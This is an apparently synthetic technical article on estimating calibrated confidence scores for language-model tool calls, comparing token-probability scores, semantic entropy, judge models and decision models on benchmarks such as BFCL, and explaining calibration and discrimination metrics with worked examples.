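# Calibrated confidence scores for language-model tool calls

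## What a confidence score for a tool call is and how it is tested

A confidence score for a tool call is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that the call is right. A tool call, or function call, is a structured request from a language model for other software to run a named function with specified arguments. The function might look up a share price, send an email, change a booking or delete a file. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026) describe function calling as the most widespread way of giving a model access to tools. Models get some calls wrong. If each call had a trustworthy score, a system could run the calls that are probably right, ask the user about the doubtful ones, or escalate them to a human reviewer or a stronger model.

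Two signals, available at different times, can supply the score. The decode probability is a single number that combines the probabilities the model assigned to the call's text as it wrote it. The judgement is a separate estimate of how likely the call is to be right, made from the request and the complete call.

### From request to result

In an example from *Switchcraft* (Agarwal, Namyar and colleagues, 2026), a user has asked an assistant to put the company Omega Industries on a watchlist. The user then tells it to "execute a transaction for 150 shares" at the current market price. The model receives this request, the conversation so far and a list of functions, each with a name, a description and the arguments it takes. The list includes `get_stock_info` and `place_order`. Before the model writes a call, a system can only estimate the probability that the call will be right by using the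 base rate (the share of all calls that are right) or by guessing from the request alone. Switchcraft takes the second approach, predicting which of eight models will answer a request correctly before any of them has written a call.

The model first calls `get_stock_info`, gets back a price of 457.23, and then writes the order. It writes the order in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, starting with the function name `place_order`, followed by "Buy", the symbol OMEG, the price and the amount. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it wrote gives the simplest form of the decode probability. This score is available as soon as the last token is written and requires no extra computation by the model.

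A judge can compare the whole call with the request only once the call's name and arguments are complete, at which point nothing has yet changed in the outside world. The judge also needs the result of the earlier tool call, because an order at 557.23 is well formed and only the returned price of 457.23 shows that it is wrong. The judge can be an ordinary language model or a decision model, which returns probabilities over a fixed set of answers without generating text. *Judges Follow the Reference* (2026) compares two decision models with five language models as judges.

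If the software then runs the call, the tool returns a confirmation, some data or an error message. That result may show whether the call was right, but it comes too late to prevent a wrong share order. The software therefore needs the confidence score after the model finishes writing the call and before the call runs.

### Why a wrong call can cost more than a wrong sentence

Software runs a wrong call as written, whereas a person who reads a wrong sentence can still doubt it. In the Omega example, small errors in the text have large effects. Writing "Sell" instead of "Buy" does the opposite of what the user wanted, and writing 1500 as the amount commits ten times the intended money. Ye and colleagues single out money transfers and data deletion, which may be impossible to undo.

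Some wrong tool calls do much more damage than others. *MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) compares two mistakes. In the first, a model asked how many grand slams Serena Williams has won looks up Venus Williams, and the user is misinformed, much as if the model had simply answered wrongly. In the second, a model asked to remove a file named slash.txt issues `rm -rf /`, a command to delete the entire file system. A 0.9 chance of being right may be enough for the tennis query but far too low for the deletion, so the threshold for acting has to depend on how much harm an error would do. Some wrong calls do no harm because they are too malformed for any software to parse. Ye and colleagues exclude these from their tests, reasoning that a call that never runs needs no warning. Such malformed calls made up an average of 3.4% of outputs across eight models on the study's pooled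 set of answerable requests.

### What counts as right

Testing a score requires a set of calls labeled right or wrong. The labels usually come from comparing each call with a reference call, the correct call that a benchmark's builders supply for each request. Subramani and colleagues use the strictest rule, exact match, which counts a call as right only if it is identical to the reference. A language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, generated their references, using feedback from running the calls to find ones that were presumably correct.

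A somewhat looser rule compares syntax trees. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025) introduced it for tool calls in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, now the usual benchmark in the field. A syntax tree represents code by its structure, with the function at the top and its arguments and their values below. It leaves out details such as punctuation and whitespace (*Reasoning through Exploration*, 2025), so two calls match if they differ only in spacing or in the order of their named arguments. The checker compares function names, argument names, types and values without running the calls, so it can cover thousands of functions.

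The third method runs the calls in a simulated environment and checks the state of the system afterwards. For BFCL's multi-turn tasks, Agarwal and colleagues mark a turn as correct if the final state matches the one the reference calls produce and every result of the reference calls also appears among the model's results. A model that makes a mistake and repairs it within the turn therefore gets credit. Depending on the model, between 12% and 45% of correct turns contained at least one failed call. Labelling whole turns is a drawback for testing confidence in single calls, because a failed call inside a successful turn has no label of its own.

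All of these rules can reject calls that would have worked. Agarwal and colleagues collected cases from the BFCL syntax-tree checker:

- A model searched for books with the keywords "haunted house" and "mystery". The reference listed the same two in the opposite order, and the checker compares lists item by item.
- A model left out `page=0`, although the function's description gives 0 as the default.
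- A model wrote a birth date as 1990-05-15T00:00:00, without the final Z that stands for universal time. (Strictly, a time without the Z is local time, so whether this variant is harmless depends on the tool.)

Researchers wrote a more lenient checker and ran it and BFCL's own checker on one model's answers to 2,351 single-turn BFCL requests. The lenient checker accepted 67 calls that BFCL's rejected, and rejected 6 that BFCL's accepted. BFCL's checker did far worse on 60,000 requests from another collection, xLAM, where it scored the same model at 17% accuracy, compared with 82% under the lenient checker. One reason is that BFCL's checker stops with an error on certain common argument types.

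A lenient check can instead pass a wrong call. *PluginEval* (2026) uses a language model, which can recognise two wordings of the same argument, to compare each call with a human-verified reference. It forbids the model to accept a call just because the call looks plausible. This precaution seems sensible. Agarwal and colleagues tried a strong language model as a labeller but dropped it because it often passed calls with subtly wrong argument values.

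References also contain errors. Agarwal and colleagues corrected 71 reference calls in ConFETTI, a benchmark of 506 conversational requests. They also reworded 86 of the requests, nearly always because the user had given a date without a year while the reference included a specific year. The Omega request has a similar gap because it doesn't specify whether to buy or sell. The reference uses "Buy", so a model that sensibly asked first would be marked wrong.

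*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) compared official labels with expert judgments. Three experts reviewed complete records of 496 tasks from four benchmarks and disagreed with the official verdict on 92 of them (18.5%). These included 40 of 200 tasks from BFCL and 11 of 112 from the retail part of τ²-Bench, which checks the state of a database after a simulated customer-service conversation. Eight of those 11 were successes that the benchmark had marked as failures, and three were the reverse. In one of the three, a user asked to return two orders and the agent only transferred the user to a human. The agent passed because the database had not changed and the scoring rules did not explicitly require the return.

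The 18.5% error rate applies to verdicts on whole tasks, not to labels on single calls, but similar errors in those labels would still distort any test of confidence. If a checker rejects one correct call in ten and accepts no wrong ones, a group of calls with a true accuracy of 0.90 will have a measured accuracy of 0.81. An accurate confidence score of 0.9 will then appear nine percentage points too high.

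### Measuring calibration and discrimination

Calibration and discrimination are separate properties, and both can be measured from scores and labels. Calibration is how closely the scores match observed accuracy. If the scores are well calibrated, about 90% of the calls scored 0.9 are right. Discrimination is how well the scores rank right calls above wrong ones.

In a hypothetical set of 100 tool calls, a system gives 50 calls a confidence score of 0.9, and 40 of those are right. It gives the other 50 a score of 0.6, and 30 of those are right. The base rate, which is the share of all calls that are right, is 70%.

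Expected calibration error (ECE) is the commonest measure of calibration. It sorts the calls into groups by score, takes the absolute gap between mean score and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size. The calls scored 0.9 have an accuracy of 0.8, a gap of 0.1, and the calls scored 0.6 have no gap:

ECE = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05

Real scores take many values, so whoever computes ECE has to choose how to group them. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026), for example, uses ten bins of equal width. With bins, a tiny change in scores can cause a large jump in ECE. If 50 wrong calls score 0.499 and 50 right calls score 0.501, with a bin edge at 0.5, ECE is about 0.5. If the wrong calls score 0.501 instead, all the calls share one bin with a mean score of 0.501 and an accuracy of 0.5, and ECE is almost zero.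 Smooth ECE (smECE) avoids these jumps. It estimates the accuracy at any given score as a weighted average over calls with nearby scores, giving the nearest the most weight, and it sets the width of that neighbourhood from the data. Ye and colleagues and Subramani and colleagues both report smECE for tool calls.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the score and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right call and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. In the example:

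Brier = (40 × 0.1² + 10 × 0.9² + 30 × 0.4² + 20 × 0.6²) / 100 = 0.205

Its advantage over ECE is that it splits into parts:

Brier = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the calibration error with each group's gap squared, so a high value is bad despite the name. Here it is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. Resolution is the squared distance between each group's accuracy and the base rate, averaged in the same way. It is higher when the score separates calls into groups with different accuracies. The two groups have accuracies of 0.8 and 0.6, each 0.1 away from 0.7, so resolution is 0.01. Uncertainty is the base rate times its complement, 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and doesn't depend on the score. The sum is 0.005 − 0.01 + 0.21 = 0.205. The split is exact here because all the calls in a group have the same score, but it is only approximate when bins mix different scores.

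The standard measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly picked right call has a higher score than a randomly picked wrong call, with ties counting half. Random scores give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1. The 70 right and 30 wrong calls in the example make 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong call. The right call has the higher score in 40 × 20 = 800 pairs, and the two tie in 40 × 10 + 30 × 20 = 1,000. AUROC is therefore (800 + 500) / 2,100, or about 0.62.

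A system that scored every one of these calls 0.7 would be perfectly calibrated, since 70% of them are right. The table compares it with the original system and with an ideal one that scores every right call 1 and every wrong call 0.

| Score | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.205 | 0.62 |
| Always 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
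| Ideal | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 | 1 |

ECE gives the same result for the constant score as for the ideal one, and it ranks both above the score that carries some information. Subramani and colleagues, who use the same constant of 0.7, call a system with such a score "mostly useless". It runs either every call or none, whatever the threshold.

Scores close to this extreme occur in practice. Alves and Vermeersch tested several scores on question answering, not on tool calls. When they had a small language model state the probability that its answer was correct, these probabilities had an ECE of 0.07, a resolution of 0.012 and an AUROC of 0.57. A classifier they trained on the model's internal activations had a worse ECE of 0.22, but a better resolution of 0.064 and a better AUROC of 0.88. Choosing by ECE alone would therefore favor the stated probabilities, even though they barely separate right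 answers from wrong ones.

AUROC also has limits. It depends only on how the scores are ranked, so dividing every score by ten leaves it unchanged, even though a call that scored 0.9 now scores 0.09. A good AUROC on each of several tools also doesn't guarantee a good one overall. Suppose one tool's correct calls score 0.9 and its wrong calls 0.8, while another tool's correct calls score 0.7 and its wrong calls 0.6. Each tool alone has an AUROC of 1, but pooling equal numbers of all four kinds of call lowers it to 0.75, because the first tool's wrong calls outrank the second tool's correct ones. Ye and colleagues test on pooled tasks because a deployed system would rarely keep a separate threshold for each kind of request.

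Calibration results also depend on the share of right calls in the test set (the base rate), which the set's builders often choose. Two of the three benchmarks in *Judges Follow the Reference* pair every right call with a wrong one, which fixes the base rate at 50%. The third has 347 right calls and 644 wrong ones, a base rate of 35%. If we reweight the 100 calls in the example so that half are right, only 63% of the calls scored 0.9 are right, while AUROC stays at 0.62.

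## Scores from the probability of the output

A decode probability combines the probabilities of all the tokens in a call, such as 20 probabilities for a 20-token call, into one number. Ye and colleagues, whose study supplies most of the evidence on tool calls, compared three ways to do this, called G-NLL, AVG and MAX. All three use a single call generated by greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most probable token at every step.

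### Three formulas

For a call of L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L, the scores are:

- G-NLL, the product: p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L
- AVG, the geometric mean: (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L)^(1/L)
- MAX, the lowest probability: min(p₁, p₂, …, p_L)

The names come from the logarithmic form of the same scores. The negative logarithm of a probability is 0 for a token with probability 1 and grows as the probability falls. G-NLL (greedy negative log-likelihood) adds these values up, AVG averages them, and MAX takes the largest. A high value in this form means high uncertainty, so it ranks calls in the reverse order of the probabilities above.

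Suppose a model writes a call of 20 tokens. It gives 18 of them a probability of 0.999, an argument value 0.70 and a quotation mark 0.90. Then:

Product = 0.999¹⁸ × 0.70 × 0.90 ≈ 0.62

Geometric mean = 0.62^(1/20) ≈ 0.976

Lowest probability = 0.70

Part of the doubt in the product is harmless. A model may hesitate over a quotation mark because it could write a single one instead of a double one, and both give the same call. The argument value is different, since another choice there would change what the software does. A score can leave out the tokens that carry no meaning. If the quotation mark and nine of the near-certain tokens are mere syntax, ten tokens remain:

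| Score | All 20 tokens | 10 meaningful tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Product (G-NLL) | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Geometric mean (AVG) | 0.976 | 0.964 |
| Lowest probability (MAX) | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The product rises because it no longer includes the quotation mark's probability. The geometric mean falls because it now averages the doubtful value with fewer near-certain tokens. The lowest probability stays the same, but it would have changed if the quotation mark had been the least certain token.

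Length also affects the scores differently. If the same call contained an email body of 80 tokens, each at 0.999, the product would drop from 0.62 to 0.57, the geometric mean would rise to 0.994, and the lowest probability would stay at 0.70. The geometric mean therefore gives a long call a high score even when the one value that matters has a low probability, while every extra token lowers the product slightly.

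The product of the token probabilities is the probability that the model, sampling freely, would write this exact text. It can be lower than the probability that the call is right, because several texts can express the same right call and the probability is split among them. It can also be higher, because a model can assign a probability near 1 to a wrong call.

### Tests on tool calls

Ye and colleagues tested the scores on eight open-weight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters: four Qwen models, three Gemma models and Ministral-8B. The requests came from four single-turn BFCL tasks, and the benchmark's syntax-tree checker supplied the labels. In the Simple task, which has 400 requests, the model is given only the function it needs. The other three tasks have 200 requests each. Multiple adds functions that the request doesn't need, Parallel requires several calls to one function, and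 Parallel-Multiple does both.

The study compared the three formulas with two more expensive methods. Semantic entropy, which researchers developed for question answering, measures how much a model's answers vary when it responds repeatedly. The model wrote ten further calls for each request, this time sampling tokens at random according to their probabilities (a temperature of 1). The method sorts the ten calls into clusters with the same meaning and computes

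Entropy = −Σ c × log c

where c is the share of each cluster, weighted in the main version by the probabilities of the calls in it. Ten equivalent calls give an entropy of 0. With simple counts, a split of seven to three gives 0.61. The other method, P(true), shows the model its own call along with the ten samples, asks whether the call is true or false, and reads off the probability of "true". Ye and colleagues also used the number of tokens as a baseline, in case short calls were simply right more often.

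The table gives the AUROC of each method, averaged over the eight models.

| Score | Simple | Multiple | Parallel | Parallel-Multiple | All four pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product (G-NLL) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Product, meaningful tokens only | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Geometric mean (AVG) | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Lowest probability (MAX) | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
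| Semantic entropy, identical text | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, syntax tree | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| P(true) | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Number of tokens | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

The product does at least as well on every task as the methods that need more compute, though its lead is often small. The standard error for a single model is about 0.025 on the pooled set and 0.045 to 0.065 on the separate tasks, so a gap of 0.02 in one column is weak evidence of a real difference.

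The geometric mean performs about as well as the product on each task separately but worse when the tasks are pooled, probably because dividing by length removes useful information that the product retains. In the pooled set, requests that need several calls produce longer outputs and more errors, so even the number of tokens alone scores 0.61.

The order of the scores changes when they are compared on calibration. On the pooled set, the lowest probability had an smECE of 0.075, compared with 0.147 for the product. The product was underconfident because it multiplies many numbers below 1. The geometric mean was the worst calibrated. It stays close to the average token probability of 0.97, while fewer than 90% of the calls were right. A developer with no labelled calls might therefore prefer the lowest probability, which is the best calibrated without adjustment. A developer with labelled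 calls can use them to recalibrate the product, which can correct its values while keeping its better ranking.

### Why sampling adds little

Semantic entropy often beats simpler scores on question answering, but its results on tool calls are mediocre. Ye and colleagues attribute this to the models being more certain on tool calls. The average token probability was 0.97 on the pooled BFCL tasks but 0.71 on Natural Questions, a question-answering set. The function list and the required format leave a model few choices, and it is typically uncertain about fewer than five tokens in an output. Ten samples formed an average of 3.4 clusters on BFCL, compared with 6.4 on Natural Questions.

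In one example, a request to Qwen2.5-7B asked, among other things, for the value of Rodin's sculpture *The Kiss*. The function takes only a sculpture and an artist, but the model wrongly added a third argument, `year=1882`. It gave the word "year" a slightly lower probability, which reduced the product of the token probabilities. The sampled outputs all contained the same mistake and differed only in details such as the type of quotation mark, so semantic entropy indicated complete certainty.

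Sampling can miss small amounts of uncertainty. If a model gives a token a probability of 0.9, all ten samples will contain that token about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰), with no sign of the model's uncertainty. Greedy decoding gives the 0.9 directly in one pass, and it is faster. On the same four processors, the greedy outputs for all eight models took about 40 minutes and the ten samples took three hours.

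Better clustering recovers some of the loss. The original version of semantic entropy clusters two answers together if a language model judges that they imply each other. In a trial with Qwen2.5-7B, this gave an AUROC of 0.60 on tool calls, compared with 0.75 for clustering only identical texts. But requiring identical text is too strict. Clustering by syntax tree, which ignores the order of named arguments, raised the average AUROC on the pooled set from 0.72 to 0.74.

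Semantic entropy with syntax trees, a sampling method, matched or slightly exceeded the product on requests that the available functions could satisfy when it used 30 samples instead of ten, or a temperature of 1.5. Even at the standard settings, it was better than the plain product at picking out errors among the 30% most doubtful calls, where most systems would set their threshold. Scoring only the meaningful tokens closed that gap on the pooled set without any sampling.

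Repeated tool calls from larger models may vary even less. In *Proxy Confidence*, Zhao, Pandey and Misra (2026) resampled calls from two unnamed models in a widely used closed family and found that 94–96% of the repeats were identical. Agreement among five samples had an AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62 for these models, compared with 0.76 to 0.81 for two open-weight models whose calls varied more.

### Scoring only the tokens that carry meaning

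Ye and colleagues count a token as semantically meaningful if a different choice at that position would probably decide whether the output is right. These tokens include:

- the first token, which decides between making a call and declining
- the token that settles which function the model calls
- the tokens that settle which arguments it fills in
- every token of the argument values
- the punctuation that ends a call or begins another argument or call

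The rest is syntax, such as equals signs, or the remainder of a function name whose beginning already identifies it. Short rules sort the tokens by position and punctuation. The rules don't use the reference call, so a deployed system can apply them. Each output format needs its own rules, and Ye and colleagues wrote one set for Python-style calls and one for JSON. When they gave GPT-5.2 the Python rules and ten example outputs in each format, it produced JSON rules that changed the AUROC by only 0.001 on average. The hand-written JSON rules kept 54% of Ministral's tokens.

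The clearest benefit is better calibration. On the pooled set, smECE fell from 0.147 to 0.091 for the product and from 0.075 to 0.053 for the lowest probability. The product's calibration improved on nine of the ten test sets (the four tasks and six mixtures).

The rules barely changed the ranking. The average AUROC of the product rose from 0.76 to 0.78 on the pooled set, but the median difference across the eight models was zero, and a paired test found no significant gain on any of the ten sets. The zero median suggests that the higher average came from a minority of the models. The rules take almost no compute, so they are worth using for the calibration alone.

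The same reasoning applies to longer outputs. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) averages token probabilities over an agent's entire run but leaves out a final step that only submits the solution. The solution is already complete by then, so the probabilities in that step mainly reflect how ready the model is to end the run.

Ye and colleagues tested these scores by having the system decline the 30% of requests with the lowest products of probabilities over meaningful tokens. Accuracy on the remaining 70% rose from just under 92% to 96% on Simple, from 90% to 95% on Multiple, from 84% to 90% on Parallel and from 79% to 86% on Parallel-Multiple.

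The last of these figures means that out of 100 requests, the system runs calls for 70 and gets about 10 wrong. Running all 100 would produce 21 errors, so the system holds back about 11 wrong outputs, along with 19 right ones. Declining 30 requests at random would stop about six errors, and a perfect score would stop all 21. A stricter threshold still leaves errors, since 7% of the highest-scoring 10% of outputs on Parallel-Multiple were wrong.

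### Calls that should not have been made

Sometimes a model should not call any function. BFCL includes 240 requests where the only available function is unsuitable. In one, the user wants the area of a triangle and the model has only a function that computes body mass index. The models often made a call anyway. Qwen3-4B did so on 37 of the 240 requests, and Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smallest model, on 215.

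Ye and colleagues added these needless calls to the other test sets and labelled all of them as wrong. The product separated right from wrong calls slightly better than before, with an AUROC of 0.81 when the needless calls were added to the Simple task and 0.78 when they were added to all four. Semantic entropy with syntax-tree clusters reached 0.75 and 0.74, and the product's lead on these mixtures was statistically significant. Declining the 30% of requests with the lowest confidence raised accuracy from 75% to 85% on the first mixture and from 80% to 90% on the second. The models evidently assigned lower probabilities to their tokens when they called a function that didn't fit the request.

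A system can also assess whether to call a tool or answer directly before the model has written a call. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) uses the probability that the first token opens a tool call to judge whether a tool is needed. This method gave 85.6% accuracy at about 0.76 calls per task. Asking the model whether it needed a tool gave 87.1%, and a trained probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal state, gave 90.4%. These accuracies are for whole tasks, so they measure the value of the decision to call, not the correctness of any one call.

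Decode probability gives no score when a model fails to make a tool call it should have made, because there is no call to score. For example, the model might reply with text when it should have issued a refund.

### When a high probability misleads

Token probabilities measure how strongly a model favours its own wording, given its interpretation of the request. If that interpretation is wrong, every token can still have a probability near 1. For instance, the Omega Industries request didn't specify whether to buy or sell. A model that assumes such requests are purchases might give "Buy" a probability of 0.99, and that score wouldn't reflect the ambiguity in the request.

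Zhao and colleagues found a related failure when one model scored tool calls written by another. The scoring model reads the request, the function descriptions and the call, then computes the probability it would have assigned each token of the argument values. On some test sets, calls with higher probabilities were more often wrong. A generic or default value can be more probable than the unusual value a request needs, so a wrong call can score higher than a correct one.

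Their remedy is to check how much of a value's probability comes from the request:

Request-PMI = log P(value, given the request) − log P(value, with the request withheld)

PMI stands for pointwise mutual information. Suppose the second model gives the currency "USD" a probability of 0.90 with the request and 0.85 without it. The difference in logarithms is only 0.06, so the request barely changed the probability. For an order of 150 shares, the probability might rise from 0.001 without the request to 0.90 with it, a difference of 6.8. On one set of BFCL calls, this correction raised the AUROC from 0.55 to 0.71. On NESTFUL, where the output of one call feeds into the next, it lowered the AUROC from 0.64 to 0.55, perhaps because many values come from earlier results rather than the request.

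Forcing the output into a fixed format can also distort the probabilities. In constrained decoding, software blocks every token that the format forbids and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Suppose a model gives 0.70 to a reply that asks the user a question and 0.30 to the start of a tool call. If the format permits only a tool call, the 0.30 becomes 1.0, and the score no longer shows that asking was more likely. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviews earlier research that confirms this masking can alter a model's probabilities. Developers who use constrained decoding should check whether the serving software reports the probabilities from before or after the masking, and prefer those from before.

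Another problem is that many current models write out long reasoning before the call. Once the reasoning has concluded "sell 150 shares", the model only needs to copy the decision into the call, so "Sell" gets a probability near 1 whether or not the reasoning was sound. Any doubt lies in the earlier text. None of the eight models that Ye and colleagues tested reasons this way by default, so their results don't show how much this weakens the score.

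Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four models that answered multiple-choice questions without reasoning first. The probability of the chosen option ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.51 to 0.68 for the models' stated confidence. Kumaran interprets that probability as the model's evaluation of the options at the moment of choice, and treats reasoning models as a separate case. A model that reasons first may have chosen its answer long before writing it.

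Including the reasoning tokens in the score does not reliably solve the problem. *AlphaDiana* (2026) measured token entropy, which is low when a model strongly favours a few tokens, over entire runs of Gemma-4-31B rather than single tool calls, on questions that include images. The relation between entropy and correctness depended on the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. Wrong runs had higher entropy than right ones in the ZeroClaw harness. In another harness, OpenCode, many long wrong runs had low entropy, as did many wrong runs without a harness. An entropy threshold fitted in one harness could therefore favour wrong runs in another.

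### Which providers return token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read the probability of every token, but provider documentation from late 2026 shows that customers of the leading closed models mostly cannot.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log probabilities only if they set the reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6 Sol and the cheaper GPT-6 Luna accept that setting. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer it, and GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol reject it too, according to OpenAI's guide to reasoning models. Under the same rule, none of these four models returns token probabilities.

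Even when an interface returns token probabilities, they may not cover the tool call. Open Responses' *Reference Endpoints* (2026), part of an open specification for model interfaces, defines its log-probability option for the text of assistant messages, and a function call is a separate kind of output. A developer can get around this by having the model write the call as ordinary text, but the probabilities may be missing again if the request enforces a format. In a post on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports that both models returned an empty list of probabilities once the request imposed a JSON schema.

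Anthropic's compatibility layer lets software written for OpenAI's interface use Claude models. The layer's documentation, *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, lists both log-probability settings as "Ignored", so a request containing them succeeds but returns no probabilities.

Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025, and *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) presented them as a way to build more reliable applications. A developer, J_Kvt, later reported in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* that they still worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash. A reply said that 3.X models no longer return log-probabilities and that this is intended.

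If a model's probabilities are hidden, a system can sample several calls and count how many agree. Ye and colleagues tested this count with calls grouped by syntax tree, and it had an AUROC of 0.74 on the pooled set, the same as semantic entropy. The count fails when a model repeats the same call across samples, as the closed models in *Proxy Confidence* did.

The other substitute is the second model that Zhao and colleagues use, which reads the call in one pass and generates no text. A version with 14 billion parameters took a median of 123 to 159 milliseconds per call, and its AUROC stayed within 0.015 of that of a model twice its size. The quality of the plain score varied widely, from 0.55 to 0.75 across seven test sets. A second model's probabilities don't directly measure how sure the first model was.

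The evidence on decode probability comes from small models, partly because Ye and colleagues could not obtain probabilities from most of the models at the top of the BFCL ranking. The open-weight models among the leaders were too large for their hardware. Closed models gave nearly identical answers when sampled repeatedly, which shows that sampling works poorly for them but does not show that their hidden probabilities would work well.

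All the BFCL requests in the study were also single-turn, with every candidate function listed in the prompt. Ye and colleagues expect the product to keep its advantage in multi-turn tasks, because the rigid format of tool calls should concentrate uncertainty in a few tokens there too. They did not test this, and they note that errors can compound from turn to turn. A model may copy a wrong value from an earlier result into its next call and assign that value a probability close to 1.

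## Judging the finished call

A judge compares the finished call with the request, so it can catch a misreading that the token probabilities don't reveal.

The model writes the function name `place_order` before it writes the amount, so the name's probability stays the same even if the amount makes no sense. A judge reads the name and all the arguments together. It can also read material that the first model overlooked or never received, such as a company's refund policy or a note in the function's description that amounts are in cents.

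### Before or after the call runs

Judging a call before it runs can prevent harm. After a share order runs, a judge can also read the broker's confirmation, which might show that the software sold 150 shares instead of buying them. By then, the judgement can only help the system reverse the trade, tell the user or choose the next call.

The best time to judge a call therefore depends on the function. Looking up a share price changes nothing, so a system can run `get_stock_info` first and judge the call with its result. It should judge `place_order` before running it. If a judge will work before execution, a developer who tests it on stored records should remove the tool's results, because an error message could reveal that the call was wrong and make the judge seem more accurate than it is.

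Some checks don't need a judge. *LangChain4j Decision Models* (Eisele, 2026) describes a Java application that checks tool calls in an online shop before running them. Ordinary code first checks the format of the arguments and who owns the order. A decision model then answers questions about the request and the call, and a fixed policy uses the answers to allow the call, deny it or hold it for review.

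### Kinds of judge

The table lists five ways to get a judgement. They differ most in the resources they use and in whether they need access to a model's internals.

| Judge | Input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model, asked whether its call is right | Request, function descriptions, its own call | Probability of the token "true" | One more pass and a single token; needs token probabilities |
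| A stated percentage | The same | A number written as text | A few more tokens, or one more model call |
| A separate model that reasons first | Request, descriptions, policy, call | An analysis, then a verdict or percentage | A full model call; often the slowest and most expensive |
| A decision model | The same, plus questions with fixed answers | A probability for each allowed answer | One pass with no generated text |
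| A classifier on hidden states | The first model's internal activations at the last token | A probability | Very little per call; needs labelled calls and an open-weight model |

The simplest method, P(true), is to ask the model that wrote the call whether the call is correct, but a model that misread the request while writing the call may misread it again. On the BFCL tasks, P(true) ranked calls less well than the plain product of token probabilities.

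A stated percentage works with any model, including closed ones. The model can write it in the same output as its answer, but the extra field may change the answer. Alves and Vermeersch's model answered 65.4% of questions correctly without the field and 60.4% with it, across six question-answering datasets. A developer who adds a confidence field to a tool call should check whether the calls get worse. Asking for the percentage in a separate request avoids the problem but requires a second model call.

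### Decision models

A decision model receives a description of a situation, called the state, and one or more questions, each with a fixed set of possible answers. To judge a tool call, a developer would put the conversation, the function's description, any policy and the call into the state. Diogo Almeida's company TypeSafe AI released one such model, Jev, in September 2026. The *Introduction* to the company's documentation describes the answers as something "your code can use directly", since software doesn't have to extract them from text.

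OpenAI followed in October with a similar service. According to OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026), it uses GPT-6 Luna and can answer up to ten times faster than the same model through OpenAI's general interface. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) lists other decision models from Perplexity, Liquid and Cloudflare.

Jev and the Decisions API both offer three types of question:

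- A yes/no question returns the probability that the answer is yes. OpenAI calls this a predicate. TypeSafe calls it a Noul, which is short for Bernoulli, as Willison (2026) explains in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*.
- A multiple-choice question returns a probability for every option. Jev accepts between 2 and 255 options.
- A score question rates the state on ordered levels, such as harmless, serious and irreversible.

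The yes/no question "Does this call do what the user asked?" gives a confidence score directly. A score question is better suited to estimating how much harm an error would do. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) quotes an engineer at the software company Datadog who uses the API to score the risk of commands written by agents.

For multiple-choice questions, Jev also returns a number called "confidence". Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Attack, Different Judge*, give its formula, where n is the number of options and p_max is the probability of the most likely one:

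Confidence = (n × p_max − 1) / (n − 1)

The confidence is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if one option has all the probability. Suppose a developer offers four options for judging a tool call: "right", "wrong function", "wrong argument" and "ask the user first". If "right" gets 0.70 and the others get 0.10 each, the confidence is (4 × 0.70 − 1) / 3 = 0.60.

To decide whether to run a call, a system should use the probability of the option "right" instead of this confidence, which can be high even when that probability is low. If "wrong argument" gets a probability of 0.97, the confidence is 0.96, and a system that runs every call with a confidence above 0.9 would run a call that the judge rated almost certainly wrong. The confidence also depends on how many options the developer offers. A top probability of 0.60 gives a confidence of 0.20 with two options and 0.47 with four.

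TypeSafe hasn't published how Jev computes its probabilities, but Tang and Zheng describe how several open decision models do it. Many are ordinary language models that stop just before writing an answer. Software takes the probabilities of the tokens for the allowed answers and rescales them to add up to 1. If "yes" has a probability of 0.36, "no" has 0.04 and other words share the remaining 0.60, the model returns 0.36 / 0.40 = 0.90 for "yes". Laya, another open model, places a marker beside each option and scores the markers.

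A developer with an open-weight language model can read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" in the same way. Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 early papers on decision models and found no evidence that the special interface itself makes answers more accurate. Jev's clearest advantages are speed and price.

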